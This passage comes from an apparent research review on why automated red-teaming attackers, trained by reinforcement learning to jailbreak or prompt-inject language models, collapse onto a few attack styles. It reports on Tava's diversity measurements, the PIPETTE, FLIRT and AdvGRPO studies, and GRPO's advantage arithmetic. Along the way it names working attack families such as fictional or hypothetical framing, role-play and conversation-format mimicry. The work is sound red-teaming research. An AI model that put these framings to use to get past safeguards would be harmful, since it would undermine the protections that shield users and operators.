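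The narrowing may have affected the targets too. In the better of two training runs, only 4.7% of attacks on one standard benchmark succeeded against the target, compared with 24.0% of attacks from a collection of older jailbreaks that differed from those used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain the difference.

Tava's version had 12 rounds, each with two updates to the attacker and one to the target. After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 behaviors that Tava had kept out of training. Tava tested these against the original target, so improvements in the target's defenses couldn't hide improvements in the attacker. He decided in advance that a run would count as showing reduced diversity if its ADR and the whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75, and if the attacker had become clearly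 more successful without breaking several other limits. None of the three runs met this criterion after round 4 or round 8, but all of them met it after round 12.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR early in training | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| ADR at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR at the final check, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
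| Largest family's share of successes, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Diversity rose before it fell in two of the runs. In run 2, ADR reached 1.66 after the second update, so a measurement taken then would have suggested that training makes attacks more varied. In run 1, it stayed above 1 for eight updates. The decline was also uneven, and ADR in run 1 rose from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18. A single measurement of a trained attacker is therefore weak evidence of how training affects diversity.

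Success and diversity moved in opposite directions over the 24 updates, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because ADR correlated almost as strongly with the number of updates, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

Length accounts for some of the decline. The attacks in runs 1 and 3 roughly doubled in length, and those in run 2 grew by 16%. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADR was 0.07 to 0.09 higher. All three values were still clearly below 1, but no confidence interval lay entirely below 0.75. Tava added this comparison after designing the study, and almost all of the late attacks in two runs were in the longest band, which has no upper limit. The attackers probably lost about 30% of their spread for reasons other than length, but that estimate is quite uncertain.

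Judged by family shares, run 1 collapsed onto a few families and run 3 did not, although both ended with an ADR of 0.63. At the last update, 79% of run 1's successes used hypothetical framing, while run 3's were divided among four families, with 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. In run 1, the entropy of the family shares was 0.29 to 0.38 of the maximum over the last four updates, or about two effective families. In run 3 it stayed between 0.60 and 0.71 throughout, or roughly four. Run 3's attacks on the same behavior still became more alike, even though its mix of families stayed fairly broad.

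The untrained attackers had only 20 successes between them, and these fell into three of Tava's seven families, with 65% in one. The last three batches of training attacks in each run produced 5,616 successes in at least six families. By raw count, training doubled the number of families with successful attacks. Part of this increase comes from having more successes, but random draws of 20 from the later pool would still contain about four families on average. The comparison is rough, because it pools three runs and the two sets of successes come from different behaviors. Even so, it shows that ADR leaves out whether attacks succeed, since the untrained attackers' wide spread consisted mostly of failed attacks.

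An embedding model assigned the study's family labels by matching each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions, and no person checked the labels. The same model also produced the ADR values, so the two measures can share errors.

Tava ended training for budget reasons, but only after seeing that the confidence intervals of all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. With a measure that fluctuates this much, stopping when it happens to be low exaggerates the effect. He drew new attacks for the final check after deciding to stop, but between 47% and 74% of them were identical to attacks from the previous checkpoint. He never used the test behaviors he had set aside at the start. The drop is large enough, and similar enough across the runs, that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its exact size is much less certain than the narrow range from 0.61 to 0.63 suggests.

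### A larger collection of attacks, a weaker defense

If attacks bunch together, a developer who trains on them should get less protection than one would expect from their number. *PIPETTE* tested this with two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning. Each spent 250 training steps attacking a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 pairs of tasks, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's task. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also produced more working attacks, 7,132 against 4,282.

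The researchers then trained one copy of the target to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both copies on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training, and reported the highest of the three success rates. When they trained the copies with reinforcement learning, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 47.5% of cases and the one trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

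*PIPETTE* attributes this partly to how the two attackers maintain variety. PISmith gives its attacker a bonus for token entropy but shrinks the bonus once the average reward passes a threshold, so the pressure to explore eases as soon as the attacker finds something that works. RL-Hammer's designers tested rewards for low word overlap and for embedding distance, and found that the attacker could earn them by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while repeating the same strategy.

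To check whether the range of techniques had stopped growing, the researchers built a dictionary of strategies from each attacker's successes. A language model described how each attack redirected the target, leaving out details of the particular task, and an algorithm reduced these descriptions to a smaller set of recurring components. The researchers then found the components that best matched an unfamiliar attack, and another model rated from 1 to 5 how fully they explained how the attack worked. This rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the Explainability Score. If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, its dictionary should get better at explaining unfamiliar attacks.

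The dictionaries improved little. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 steps. Higher scores were possible, since an attacker rewarded for unexplained techniques reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two targets.

The downward drift is a reason to be cautious about the score, because each dictionary drew on all the successes up to that point, and an attacker can't lose techniques it has already found. *PIPETTE* suggests that repeated strategies may have crowded others out of the dictionary. If so, the score partly reflects how often a strategy appears, as well as whether it appears at all. The unfamiliar attacks also all imitated the formatting of a conversation, so a plateau could mean that an attacker had stopped finding anything new, or only that it had never found much like them.

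The evidence that PISmith's data made a worse defense is weaker still. With 40 task pairs, the gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is the gap between 19 and 11 hijackings. A simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives p ≈ 0.06, and this was the largest of four comparisons. The other three differed by one or two cases each:

- For Llama-3.1-8B hardened by reinforcement learning, there were 11 hijackings with PISmith's data and 10 with RL-Hammer's.
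- For the same model hardened by imitation of safe behavior, there were 8 and 6.
- For Qwen3-4B hardened by imitation, PISmith's data did slightly better, with 5 against 6.

The two collections also differed in size and in how the attackers had sampled their attacks, so variety wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, the study shows fairly clearly that more than doubling the number of tasks an attacker can break, and collecting two thirds more attacks, brought no visible gain in robustness.

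### What the attackers had in view

The Tava and *PIPETTE* studies both examined attackers trained with reinforcement learning. Their results show collapse, or at least narrowing, but they don't show that context caused it. Each of Tava's attacks started from a clean context. The attackers in *PIPETTE* received the task to inject and wrote their candidates separately, so the model couldn't see one attack while writing the next. The narrowing came from the weights, most likely because training rewarded success.

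Attacks can also collapse without this kind of training. Damianakis and Psounis found that attacks from PIMiner and AutoDojo were heavily concentrated on a few techniques, though neither system trains its attacker's weights. PIMiner's attacker reads a long library of strategies and the record of its previous attempt before it writes the next one, so context could well contribute. The concentration could also arise because the library favors strategies that worked before, or because the target may be weakest against those techniques.

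AutoPI's run from a single starting attack looks even more like fixation. It covered 20 techniques within the first 100 attempts and found no others in the next 501, and 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from the starting attack. But the model had been told to write variants in the same style. Damianakis and Psounis didn't run any of these attackers both with and without the earlier attempts in context, which would separate the effect of context from other causes.

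## Do a model's earlier outputs narrow its later ones?

An attacker can imitate the earlier attacks in its context, which would be fixation, or it can use them as a record of what it has already tried and avoid repeating them. In the second case, a role-play attack would make another role-play attack less likely than it would be from a clean context, and keeping earlier attacks in the context would make later ones more varied.

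Training encourages a model both to imitate its earlier outputs and to depart from them. Models learn to predict text, and text usually goes on as it began, so four examples in one style make a fifth in that style likely. Developers rely on this when they put sample outputs in a prompt. But people who write lists seldom repeat an item, and models learn from those lists too. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, including requests for something different. A model can do both at once by keeping an earlier attack's technique while avoiding its wording.

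### Earlier answers as a record

On some tasks, models clearly move away from what they have already written. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) tested five Qwen3 models on school math problems, asking for several solutions to each. In one condition, the model wrote each solution independently. In another, it saw the solutions so far and had to add a new one. The researchers reduced the solutions to their arithmetic steps and calculated the share of distinct steps.

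The share was higher for all five models when the context included earlier solutions. It rose from 35% to 80% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 48% to 56% for the model that changed least. One model's accuracy also fell from 94% to 73%, so some of its new steps were probably wrong. Accuracy fell by at most four percentage points for the other four.

The wording of the request also matters. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared two ways of asking a model for another answer while its earlier answers were in context. In one category of task, Claude 4 Sonnet gave an average of 1.57 distinct answers after a general request and 3.13 after a request worded for that kind of task. In another category, the average rose from 2.98 to 4.62. The earlier answers were in context in both cases, so their presence alone didn't determine how varied the later ones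 were.

A model may also try to disregard its earlier outputs. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick digits at random, sometimes with its previous picks in view. In its reasoning before answering, the model called the previous picks irrelevant and the next one an independent draw. This was only a stated plan, and the earlier digits could still have influenced the choice.

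There are also anecdotes of models sticking with an idea. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024) describes a team that used ChatGPT in an engineering challenge to launch a dart. The model kept proposing refinements to one mechanism after the mechanism's performance had stopped improving. It switched only when the team said they had reached a plateau and wanted to test another of the original ideas, which left little time to build one. But the team had been asking for help with that mechanism, so the model may just have been answering the question, and nobody tried the same request in a fresh conversation.

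Some systems are built to make a model treat its history as a record. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had models produce 200 batches of five ideas on topics such as sustainable packaging. Their system writes a new prompt for each batch, with a short, labeled summary of the model's history instead of the full transcript. The summary lists the ten most recently accepted ideas as things not to repeat, names five ideas from overcrowded areas, and shows how many ideas each category has so far.

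Two filters then check each new idea. One discards ideas that the model rates as likely to occur to another model, and the other discards ideas too similar to a stored one. With the whole system running, none of the ideas in the last 50 batches closely resembled an idea from the first 50, compared with 5.6% when the model saw none of its earlier ideas. Because the similarity filter uses the same threshold as this measure, the number of distinct clusters is better evidence. Every run of the full system produced 17 or 18 clusters, while runs without it produced between 2 and 17. Lingo and Chhajer also found that neither the rewritten prompt nor the similarity filter was enough alone.

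*BenchEvolver* (2026) works more like a red-teaming loop, because it searches for tasks that a target model fails, although the tasks are not attacks. It summarizes accepted and failed attempts for the model that proposes the next task. A second memory records which families of changes have already worked across the whole run. A new task from one of those families has to raise the difficulty by more than usual to be accepted. This rule limits how many imitative tasks are accepted, even if the proposing model imitates the history.

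### Fitness products from people and models

The fullest comparison of people and models comes from marketing research. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) recruited 121 people online and asked each for ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. To keep out chatbot-generated ideas, they excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, which left 99 people. GPT-4o then did the same task in 99 separate sessions. Each new request included the session's earlier ideas, just as people could see their own.

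GPT-4o also sorted the ideas. It gave each one a context (nine options, such as strength or recovery), a psychological need (nine options, such as fun or convenience) and a product form (ten options, such as an app or a wearable), for a total of 28 categories. Portable dumbbells for vacations, for example, count as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. A person's or session's first idea therefore covers three categories, and each later idea can add up to three more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the same ideas, it chose the same label as GPT-4o 77% of the time.

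Deng and colleagues used categories because embeddings react too strongly to wording. Two people's ideas about eating more fruit had a cosine similarity of 0.37, while the model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because the model described both with sensors, tracking and a companion app.

They then measured diversity between and within sessions. For between-session diversity, they drew ten participants at random, counted the categories covered by their ten first ideas, and averaged the count over 100 draws. For within-session diversity, they counted how many categories each participant had covered after one idea, two ideas and so on up to ten, and fitted a straight line to the counts. The slope is the rate at which new categories appear, and they treated a low slope as a sign of fixation.

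| | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 14.05 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, draft and revise | 9.28 | 1.354 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.14 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.22 | 0.992 |

People and GPT-4o found new categories at almost exactly the same rate, but people's first ideas were much more varied. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.29 categories, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.71. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, did far worse, with 4.22. The lowest possible score is three, so its separate sessions must have started with nearly the same product almost every time.

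The weak starts carried through to the full collections. The 99 people used all 28 categories, in 208 different combinations of context, need and form. The 99 GPT-4o sessions produced as many ideas but used 23 categories in 89 combinations. A higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, barely helped. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 added eight combinations, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled.

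### Does a slow rate show fixation?

A rate of about one new category per idea is well below the maximum of three, and Deng and colleagues conclude that people and models both show substantial "fixation-like behavior". They propose that early ideas activate related patterns in the model, which shape the later ones. But a generator that draws every idea independently from a narrow distribution would also add new categories more slowly as it went on, because of the sampling effect that Perttula and Liikkanen pointed out in studies of people.

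Consider a generator with no memory at all. For each idea, it picks one of four contexts, one of five needs and one of five product forms, all at random and with equal probability. The expected number of categories after n ideas is

4 × [1 − (3/4)^n] + 10 × [1 − (4/5)^n]

This gives 3 categories after one idea, 5.35 after two and 12.7 after ten. The tenth idea adds only about a third of a category, because most categories have already appeared. Although no idea in this example influences another, a straight line fitted to the ten expected values has a slope of 1.02, almost exactly the rate for both the people and GPT-4o.

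Real models behave this way too. When Lingo and Chhajer cleared the conversation before every batch, the average distance from each new idea to the closest earlier one still fell from 1.0 to about 0.2. It fell because each new idea had more earlier ones to resemble, not because the model fixated on earlier ideas, which were no longer in its context.

The slope therefore doesn't distinguish fixation from a narrow distribution, but the first ideas can help. Each session's first idea is generated with no earlier ideas in context, so the first ideas of ten sessions are ten independent attempts. For GPT-4o, these cover 8.71 categories. A single continued session starts with three categories and adds about 1.02 with each of the next nine ideas, reaching roughly 12. That estimate is probably a little low, because the real curve is steepest at the start. If earlier ideas had narrowed later ones,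 the continued session should have covered fewer categories than the ten separate attempts, but it covered more.

The same holds for the other two models. A continued session covers about 11 categories with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 9.14 for ten first ideas, and about 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 4.22. People show the reverse, with one person's ten ideas covering about 12 categories and ten people's first ideas covering 14.29. This difference may come from the variety of jobs, hobbies and bodies among ten people rather than from fixation.

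On balance, the models seem to have used their earlier fitness ideas as a record of what they had already covered, though they could also have imitated them to some extent. Ten products that all track progress with sensors can still fall into several contexts and forms, so a shared feature could run through a whole session without lowering the count much. Detecting that would require giving the model different first ideas at random and checking which of their features turn up later, but Deng and colleagues let the model choose its own first idea in each session. Still, their figures don't support the view that earlier ideas reduced the overall range. If attackers behave in the same way, deleting their earlier attacks would remove something that was helping.

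### Personas and second drafts

Deng and colleagues also tried giving each session a persona. One set of 99 consisted of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, and they drew the other at random from a public collection of over 200,000 invented people, such as a retired politician or a college student who enjoys Zumba. The invented people worked better. Their first ideas were about as varied as those of the human participants, and all their ideas together covered 208 combinations, matching the human total. The entrepreneurs' ideas covered 164. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the two sets' first ideas were about equally varied.

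Ordinary personas also lowered the rate of new categories, from 1.023 to 0.875 with GPT-4o and from 0.895 to 0.680 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deng and colleagues describe this as an increase in fixation caused by the persona, which stays in the context throughout. A simpler description is that each persona has a narrower range of ideas. The Zumba student may lean toward dance products from the first idea to the last, whether or not the earlier ideas are in view. Unlike fixation on an earlier output, this narrowing would remain after a context reset, because the persona is part of the original instructions.

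The other intervention was a prompt that told the model to list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then turn them into full ideas. The rate rose to 1.354 for GPT-4o, 1.204 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.410 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When 83 people followed a similar procedure, their rate was 1.035, not reliably different from the original group's 1.020.

This fits the evidence that telling people to avoid copying often has little effect, whereas models have had a lot of training in following instructions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the survey told people they could just add detail to an idea that already felt unique. Some of them may have expanded their first drafts, while the model was replacing its own.

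The new prompt also changed more than one thing for the model, which now wrote all ten ideas in one response. To test the effect of revision alone, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to revise the ideas it had originally produced one at a time. The rate rose to only 1.105, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as starting with short titles or being asked for ten different ideas from the outset. It can't have come from hiding the earlier ideas, because each title was in the context when the model wrote the next.

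With the prompt, first ideas became slightly more varied for GPT-4o, rising from 8.71 categories to 9.28, but less varied for Gemini 3.1 Pro, falling from 9.14 to 7.11. Using the prompt together with ordinary personas worked best. In collections of 830 ideas each, GPT-4o produced 240 combinations with both, compared with 196 from people.

### Other studies of "fixation" in models

Several researchers use "fixation" for something that doesn't involve earlier outputs. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the pull of familiar ideas. They wrote 81 design briefs, varied them with adjectives such as surprising or negative ones, and tested 25 prompts on five models. Each model answered with a single list, and the study didn't compare ideas written with and without earlier ones in view, so it can show that models favor conventional ideas but not that one idea leads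 to the next.

Carichon and colleagues' results are relevant to how a model can use its own output. In one group of four prompts, some told the model to generate ideas, sort them into categories, and then generate new ones outside those categories, while others simply told it to go beyond obvious answers. Two of the four were among the best prompts for novelty, ahead of most of the elaborate methods borrowed from human design practice. Carichon and colleagues suspect that directly asking the model to be unconventional mattered more than the steps of any method.

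Part of this gain comes from the novelty measure, which was an idea's distance from the ideas that two plain control prompts produced. Any prompt that changes the subject or style will tend to beat the control prompts on that score. The most novel prompts also did well on a separate score for rarity, which compares each idea with those from all the prompts, so the gain isn't only an artifact. The prompts made individual ideas more unusual but didn't make the five models much less alike, and the models kept returning to similar digital and technological solutions.

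*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) also argues that models show design fixation, mainly because of unbalanced training data. Ten novice designers created office chairs with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers compared the resulting 96 designs with 105 entries in the Red Dot design contest. About 67% of the distinct keywords in the ChatGPT descriptions didn't appear in the contest entries, and 78% of the contest keywords didn't appear in the ChatGPT descriptions.

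This is weak evidence of a narrower range. The contest entries had 398 distinct keywords, compared with 266 in the other set. Since the number of shared keywords is the same for both, the larger set was bound to have a higher percentage of unshared ones. Professional designers recognized in a contest are also a demanding standard for novices with a chatbot and half an hour.

One participant asked for a soft, cozy chair inspired by clouds and got sleek modern offices, apparently because ChatGPT associated the word "clouds" with cloud computing. That association probably came from training. Another asked for a pet area suited to working from home, and ChatGPT continued to suggest features for office chairs. That could also be a habit from training, but the session was about office chairs, so the earlier conversation might have influenced the response. Sending the same request in a new conversation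 would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues didn't do so.

### An attacker that learned from its own successes

The closest evidence from red-teaming is three years old. In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) at Amazon built an attacker to write prompts that would make an image generator produce unsafe pictures. The attacker was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Its context held an instruction and four example prompts written by people, known as seeds. After each attempt, two automatic classifiers judged the picture. If the attack had worked, the new prompt could replace one of the examples, and the attacker wrote its next prompt from the updated set.

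The researchers compared several rules for updating the examples, over 1,000 attempts each. They also tested an older method with no chain. The attacker wrote 1,000 prompts from the instruction alone, then another 1,000 using examples sampled from the first batch. Successful prompts were more likely to be sampled, and nothing from the second batch went back into the context. The table gives the range of averages across five versions of the image generator, four of which had added safety measures.

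| What happens to the examples | Unique prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each success replaces the oldest example, until no seeds remain | 33–67% | 47–67% |
| Each success replaces only the latest addition, so three seeds remain | 94–97% | 33–63% |
| A success replaces the weakest example if it scores higher | 31–89% | 41–91% |
| No chain | 97–99% | 14–34% |

The attacker repeated itself heavily when its own outputs replaced the whole set of examples, but hardly at all when three seeds stayed in place. In the method without a chain, the attacker also read examples it had written itself, but without the same repetition. Seeing its own outputs was therefore not enough to cause the repetition, which came from feeding each new success back in.

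A likely explanation is that copying builds on itself. If the attacker repeats a prompt that works, the copy usually works too and goes into the context. Two of the four examples are then identical, which makes a third copy more likely. Once all four are the same, a model trained to continue text is unlikely to write anything else. Three permanent seeds prevent this, because at least three of the examples always differ from one another.

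The scattered results fit this picture, because a chain that becomes trapped gives very different results from one that doesn't. In another test, Mehrabi and colleagues switched on the image generators' built-in safety filter and used one set of seeds. When the attacker's outputs replaced all the seeds, the share of unique prompts ranged from 6% to 95%, depending on the version of the generator. The two chains with the lowest shares, 6% and 18%, also had the highest success rates, at 81% and 78%. An attacker that has found one working prompt can reach a high success rate by repeating it.

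Other attackers gave different results. With BLOOM, a model of similar size, between 3% (about 30 of 1,000 attempts) and 84% of the prompts were unique under the same rule. With the larger Falcon, the range was 65% to 93%, and keeping the seeds made little consistent difference. The kind of target mattered too. When Mehrabi and colleagues attacked a language model instead of an image generator, with new seeds, 94% of the prompts were unique even though the attacker's outputs had replaced all the old examples. So this kind of loop can make an attacker repeat itself, but it doesn't always.

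FLIRT shows imitation in a red-teaming loop, but it doesn't measure coverage. A prompt counts as unique if it doesn't repeat another one, so 1,000 rewordings of a single technique would score 100%. Mehrabi and colleagues designed the rule that keeps three of the seeds to preserve the original intent, and they note that the new prompts stay fairly close to the seeds as a result. The attacker avoided repeating itself, but it may have done so by writing variations on a few human examples, much as Jansson and Smith's participants did. Mehrabi's team also observes that replacing all the seeds lets the attacker drift further from where it started. That might take it to a new family of attacks before it gets stuck, but they didn't sort the attacks by family to find out.

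The researchers could reduce the repetition without emptying the context. In one version, the attacker kept a new success as an example only if doing so raised a score that combined how well the examples worked with how much they differed from one another. Giving more weight to the differences led to more unique prompts but fewer successes. The attacker still imitated its examples, but they were now more varied.

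No newer red-teaming study seems to have compared these choices directly, and FLIRT's results may not carry over to current attackers. GPT-Neo was trained only to continue text, and its instruction described the kind of prompt wanted without asking for anything different from the examples. That setup strongly favors imitation. The models in the fitness experiment had extensive training in following instructions, and they moved away from their earlier ideas. A current attacker could imitate its old attacks or move away from them, depending on whether its developers present them as successes to build on or as attempts it shouldn't repeat.

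## How much of the collapse comes from rewarding success?

Some attackers produce a narrowing range of attacks even though their context never includes their earlier ones. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, often with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). Bullwinkel and colleagues used it, as did the developers of RL-Hammer and PISmith. GRPO rewards successful attacks but has no built-in reward for varied ones.

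### How GRPO trains an attacker

The attacker first writes a group of attacks on one behavior. Each starts from the same prompt, and the attacker can't see the others while it writes. The target answers them all, and the judge gives each attack a flag r, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training program then converts each flag into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the average flag in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the flags. Training makes the tokens of an attack more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

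Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The average success flag (1 for success, 0 for failure) is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. A single success among 16 would get +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for the attacker.

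The four successes get +1.73 each whether they use four techniques or one. If three of them use role-play and the fourth uses obfuscation, role-play gets three times as much reinforcement in total. *PIPETTE* suggests that rewarding success without regard to variety helps explain why the two attackers it studied stopped finding new strategies.

The full training rule also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the attacker for moving away from the untrained model. This penalty indirectly helps preserve variety, because the untrained model's attacks are more varied. Tava gave the penalty a weight of only 0.005. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1, and their attackers narrowed too, although the two setups differ in other ways.

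### How a small lead can grow

Training might narrow the attacks even if all techniques worked equally well. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO in a toy problem with three correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, one appeared more often in the samples by chance, so training reinforced it more often and it took over. This happened faster when the starting probabilities were less even. Once an answer became too rare to appear in the samples, it didn't recover.

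*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion from theory. In an idealized version of GRPO without random sampling, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays constant. With sampling, the ratio drifts only through chance differences between batches. The two analyses differ on whether one answer's lead grows by itself, but neither identifies a mechanism in GRPO that restores an even mix. Both cover correct answers in general rather than attacks.

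Some attack techniques work more often than others, which should speed up the narrowing. Suppose half the attacks in a group use a technique that works 30% of the time, and the other half use one that works 20% of the time. The average success rate is 25%, so attacks using the first technique get an average advantage of about +0.12, and those using the second get about −0.12. Training therefore makes the second technique rarer, even though it works one time in five and a developer would want to know about both weaknesses.

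*Active Attacks*, which proposes another way to train attackers, reports that even methods designed to keep attacks varied often collapse once they find prompts that earn a high reward.

### The AdvGRPO report

Tava set out to reproduce the narrowing seen in AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, which has a more detailed reward than a single flag. A judge model scores the target's response for relevance to the harmful request, harmfulness and detail. It also scores the attack for faithfulness to the request, compliance with the attacker's instructions and fluency, and this second score has half the weight. Neither score depends on whether the attack uses a different technique from other attacks.

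The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps each, changing only how they controlled token entropy. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per test goal.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The researchers applied the entropy bonus only to the first five tokens of each attack because they expected the opening to determine the strategy. The bonus lowered the attack success rate by about ten percentage points. In the samples they read, the attacker without the bonus almost always used a fictional framing. With the bonus, the settings varied more, but the attacks still placed the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario.

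Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward. That is a fair reading of the formula, but their experiment changed the entropy control and kept the reward the same.

### Six possible causes and three training runs

Tava's first study reproduced the narrowing but couldn't identify its cause, because every run used the same kind of training. His second, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, considers six possibilities:

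- The target learns to refuse attacks that used to work, which leaves the attacker with fewer options.
- Some attacks succeed more often than others even against a target that doesn't change. Tava calls this the success edge.
- The reward makes successful attacks more common in the next batch, and the effect compounds.
- Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection might favor some kinds over others.
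- A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range that it is slow to leave.
- The measurement is misleading, for example because the attacks get longer.

He trained three new attackers for 24 updates each. In the co-trained run, he retrained the target after every second attacker update. In the frozen run, the target never changed. In the slow run, he retrained the target as in the co-trained run but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of each update. All three runs used the same starting models, random seed and training behaviors.

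The table shows attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the attacker's original spread that remained. The success rates are for attacks on behaviors outside the training set, against the original target.

| | Co-trained | Frozen | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| 95% interval after 24 updates | 0.49–0.61 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.63–0.78 |
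| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even when the target was frozen and couldn't keep closing off its options. It narrowed sooner than in the co-trained run, which later reached almost the same ADR. Retraining the target therefore isn't necessary for narrowing and may delay it. That fits the early GPT-Red experiments, in which Wallace and colleagues saw narrowing more often when the target was fixed.

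The length of the delay is doubtful. Tava first retrained the target after the second attacker update, so the co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until then, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The frozen run's first two updates also moved it unusually far from the untrained model. The average KL divergence, which measures how far apart two models' predictions are, was 192 and then 2,562, compared with less than 3 for most updates. This could have given the frozen run a head start. However, the ADRs of Tava's four runs with a retrained target at the normal learning rate, including three from his first study, ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 after 12 updates. The frozen run's 0.496 is well below all of them.

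After 12 updates, the slow run had an ADR of 0.995, but only 16% of its attacks worked, so it had not learned much yet. Tava also compared the runs at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the average ADR was 0.75 in the slow run and 0.93 in the co-trained run, though each average covers at most four checkpoints. There is therefore little sign that a lower learning rate preserves more variety at the same success rate. It may still leave the attacker with somewhat more varied attacks at the end of training, because the slow run's ADR held steady at about 0.70 over its last four updates.

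The slow run also helps rule out large updates as the main cause, because it lost about 30% of its spread even though all its updates were small. The 512-attack limit seems harmless, since Tava picked those attacks at random and they were almost exactly as varied as the full set.

### The success edge

To look for a success edge, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same behavior from the previous batch. The new attack was more likely to succeed if the earlier one had, by 13 to 14 percentage points over updates 2 to 12 and by 10 to 14 points after that. This edge appeared in all three runs, including the one with a frozen target. In the other two, it was about as large just after Tava had retrained the target as between retrainings. However, each retraining was light, with about 12 optimization steps, and more thorough training might have removed the edge.

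Successful attacks were also more alike than valid attacks were overall. In the new runs, the average distance between two successes on the same behavior was 70% to 93% of the average distance between any two valid attacks. In the earlier runs, successes were closer together after each of the 72 updates. The smaller number of successes doesn't explain this by itself, because a random subset has the same expected average distance as the whole set. But each batch came from a model trained on the previous batch, so the 72 comparisons are far from independent.

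These two findings suggest how the narrowing might build up. Training reinforces attacks that are more alike than the model's attacks overall, so the next batch should be less varied, and similar attacks will again tend to succeed. In the co-trained run's early updates, 13.4% of new attacks had a successful attack as their closest match, compared with the 9.3% Tava expected by chance. This looks like movement toward earlier successes, but it could also happen without any movement, because attacks in a dense cluster are more likely to be the closest match to a new attack.

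The source of the edge is still unclear. The target may have a particular weakness, or the judge may mark some styles as successful too readily. The attacker may also get better at whatever kind of attack it writes most often, in which case training would create part of the edge that it then rewards.

### One opening takes over

The takeover is easiest to see in the first four words of the attacks. In the co-trained run, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks during updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% during the last four updates. The frozen run reached 80% to 92%, and the slow run 62% to 77%.

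Over the last six updates of the co-trained run, 62% of attacks with the common opening succeeded, compared with 52% of the others. Training still discouraged the others, because an attack's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest of its group.

The average advantages show two stages. During updates 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening averaged between +0.07 and +0.28, so training was promoting them. From update 17, their average was close to zero, while the other attacks averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so once nearly every attack starts the same way, the average for those attacks stays close to zero and training mostly discourages the others.

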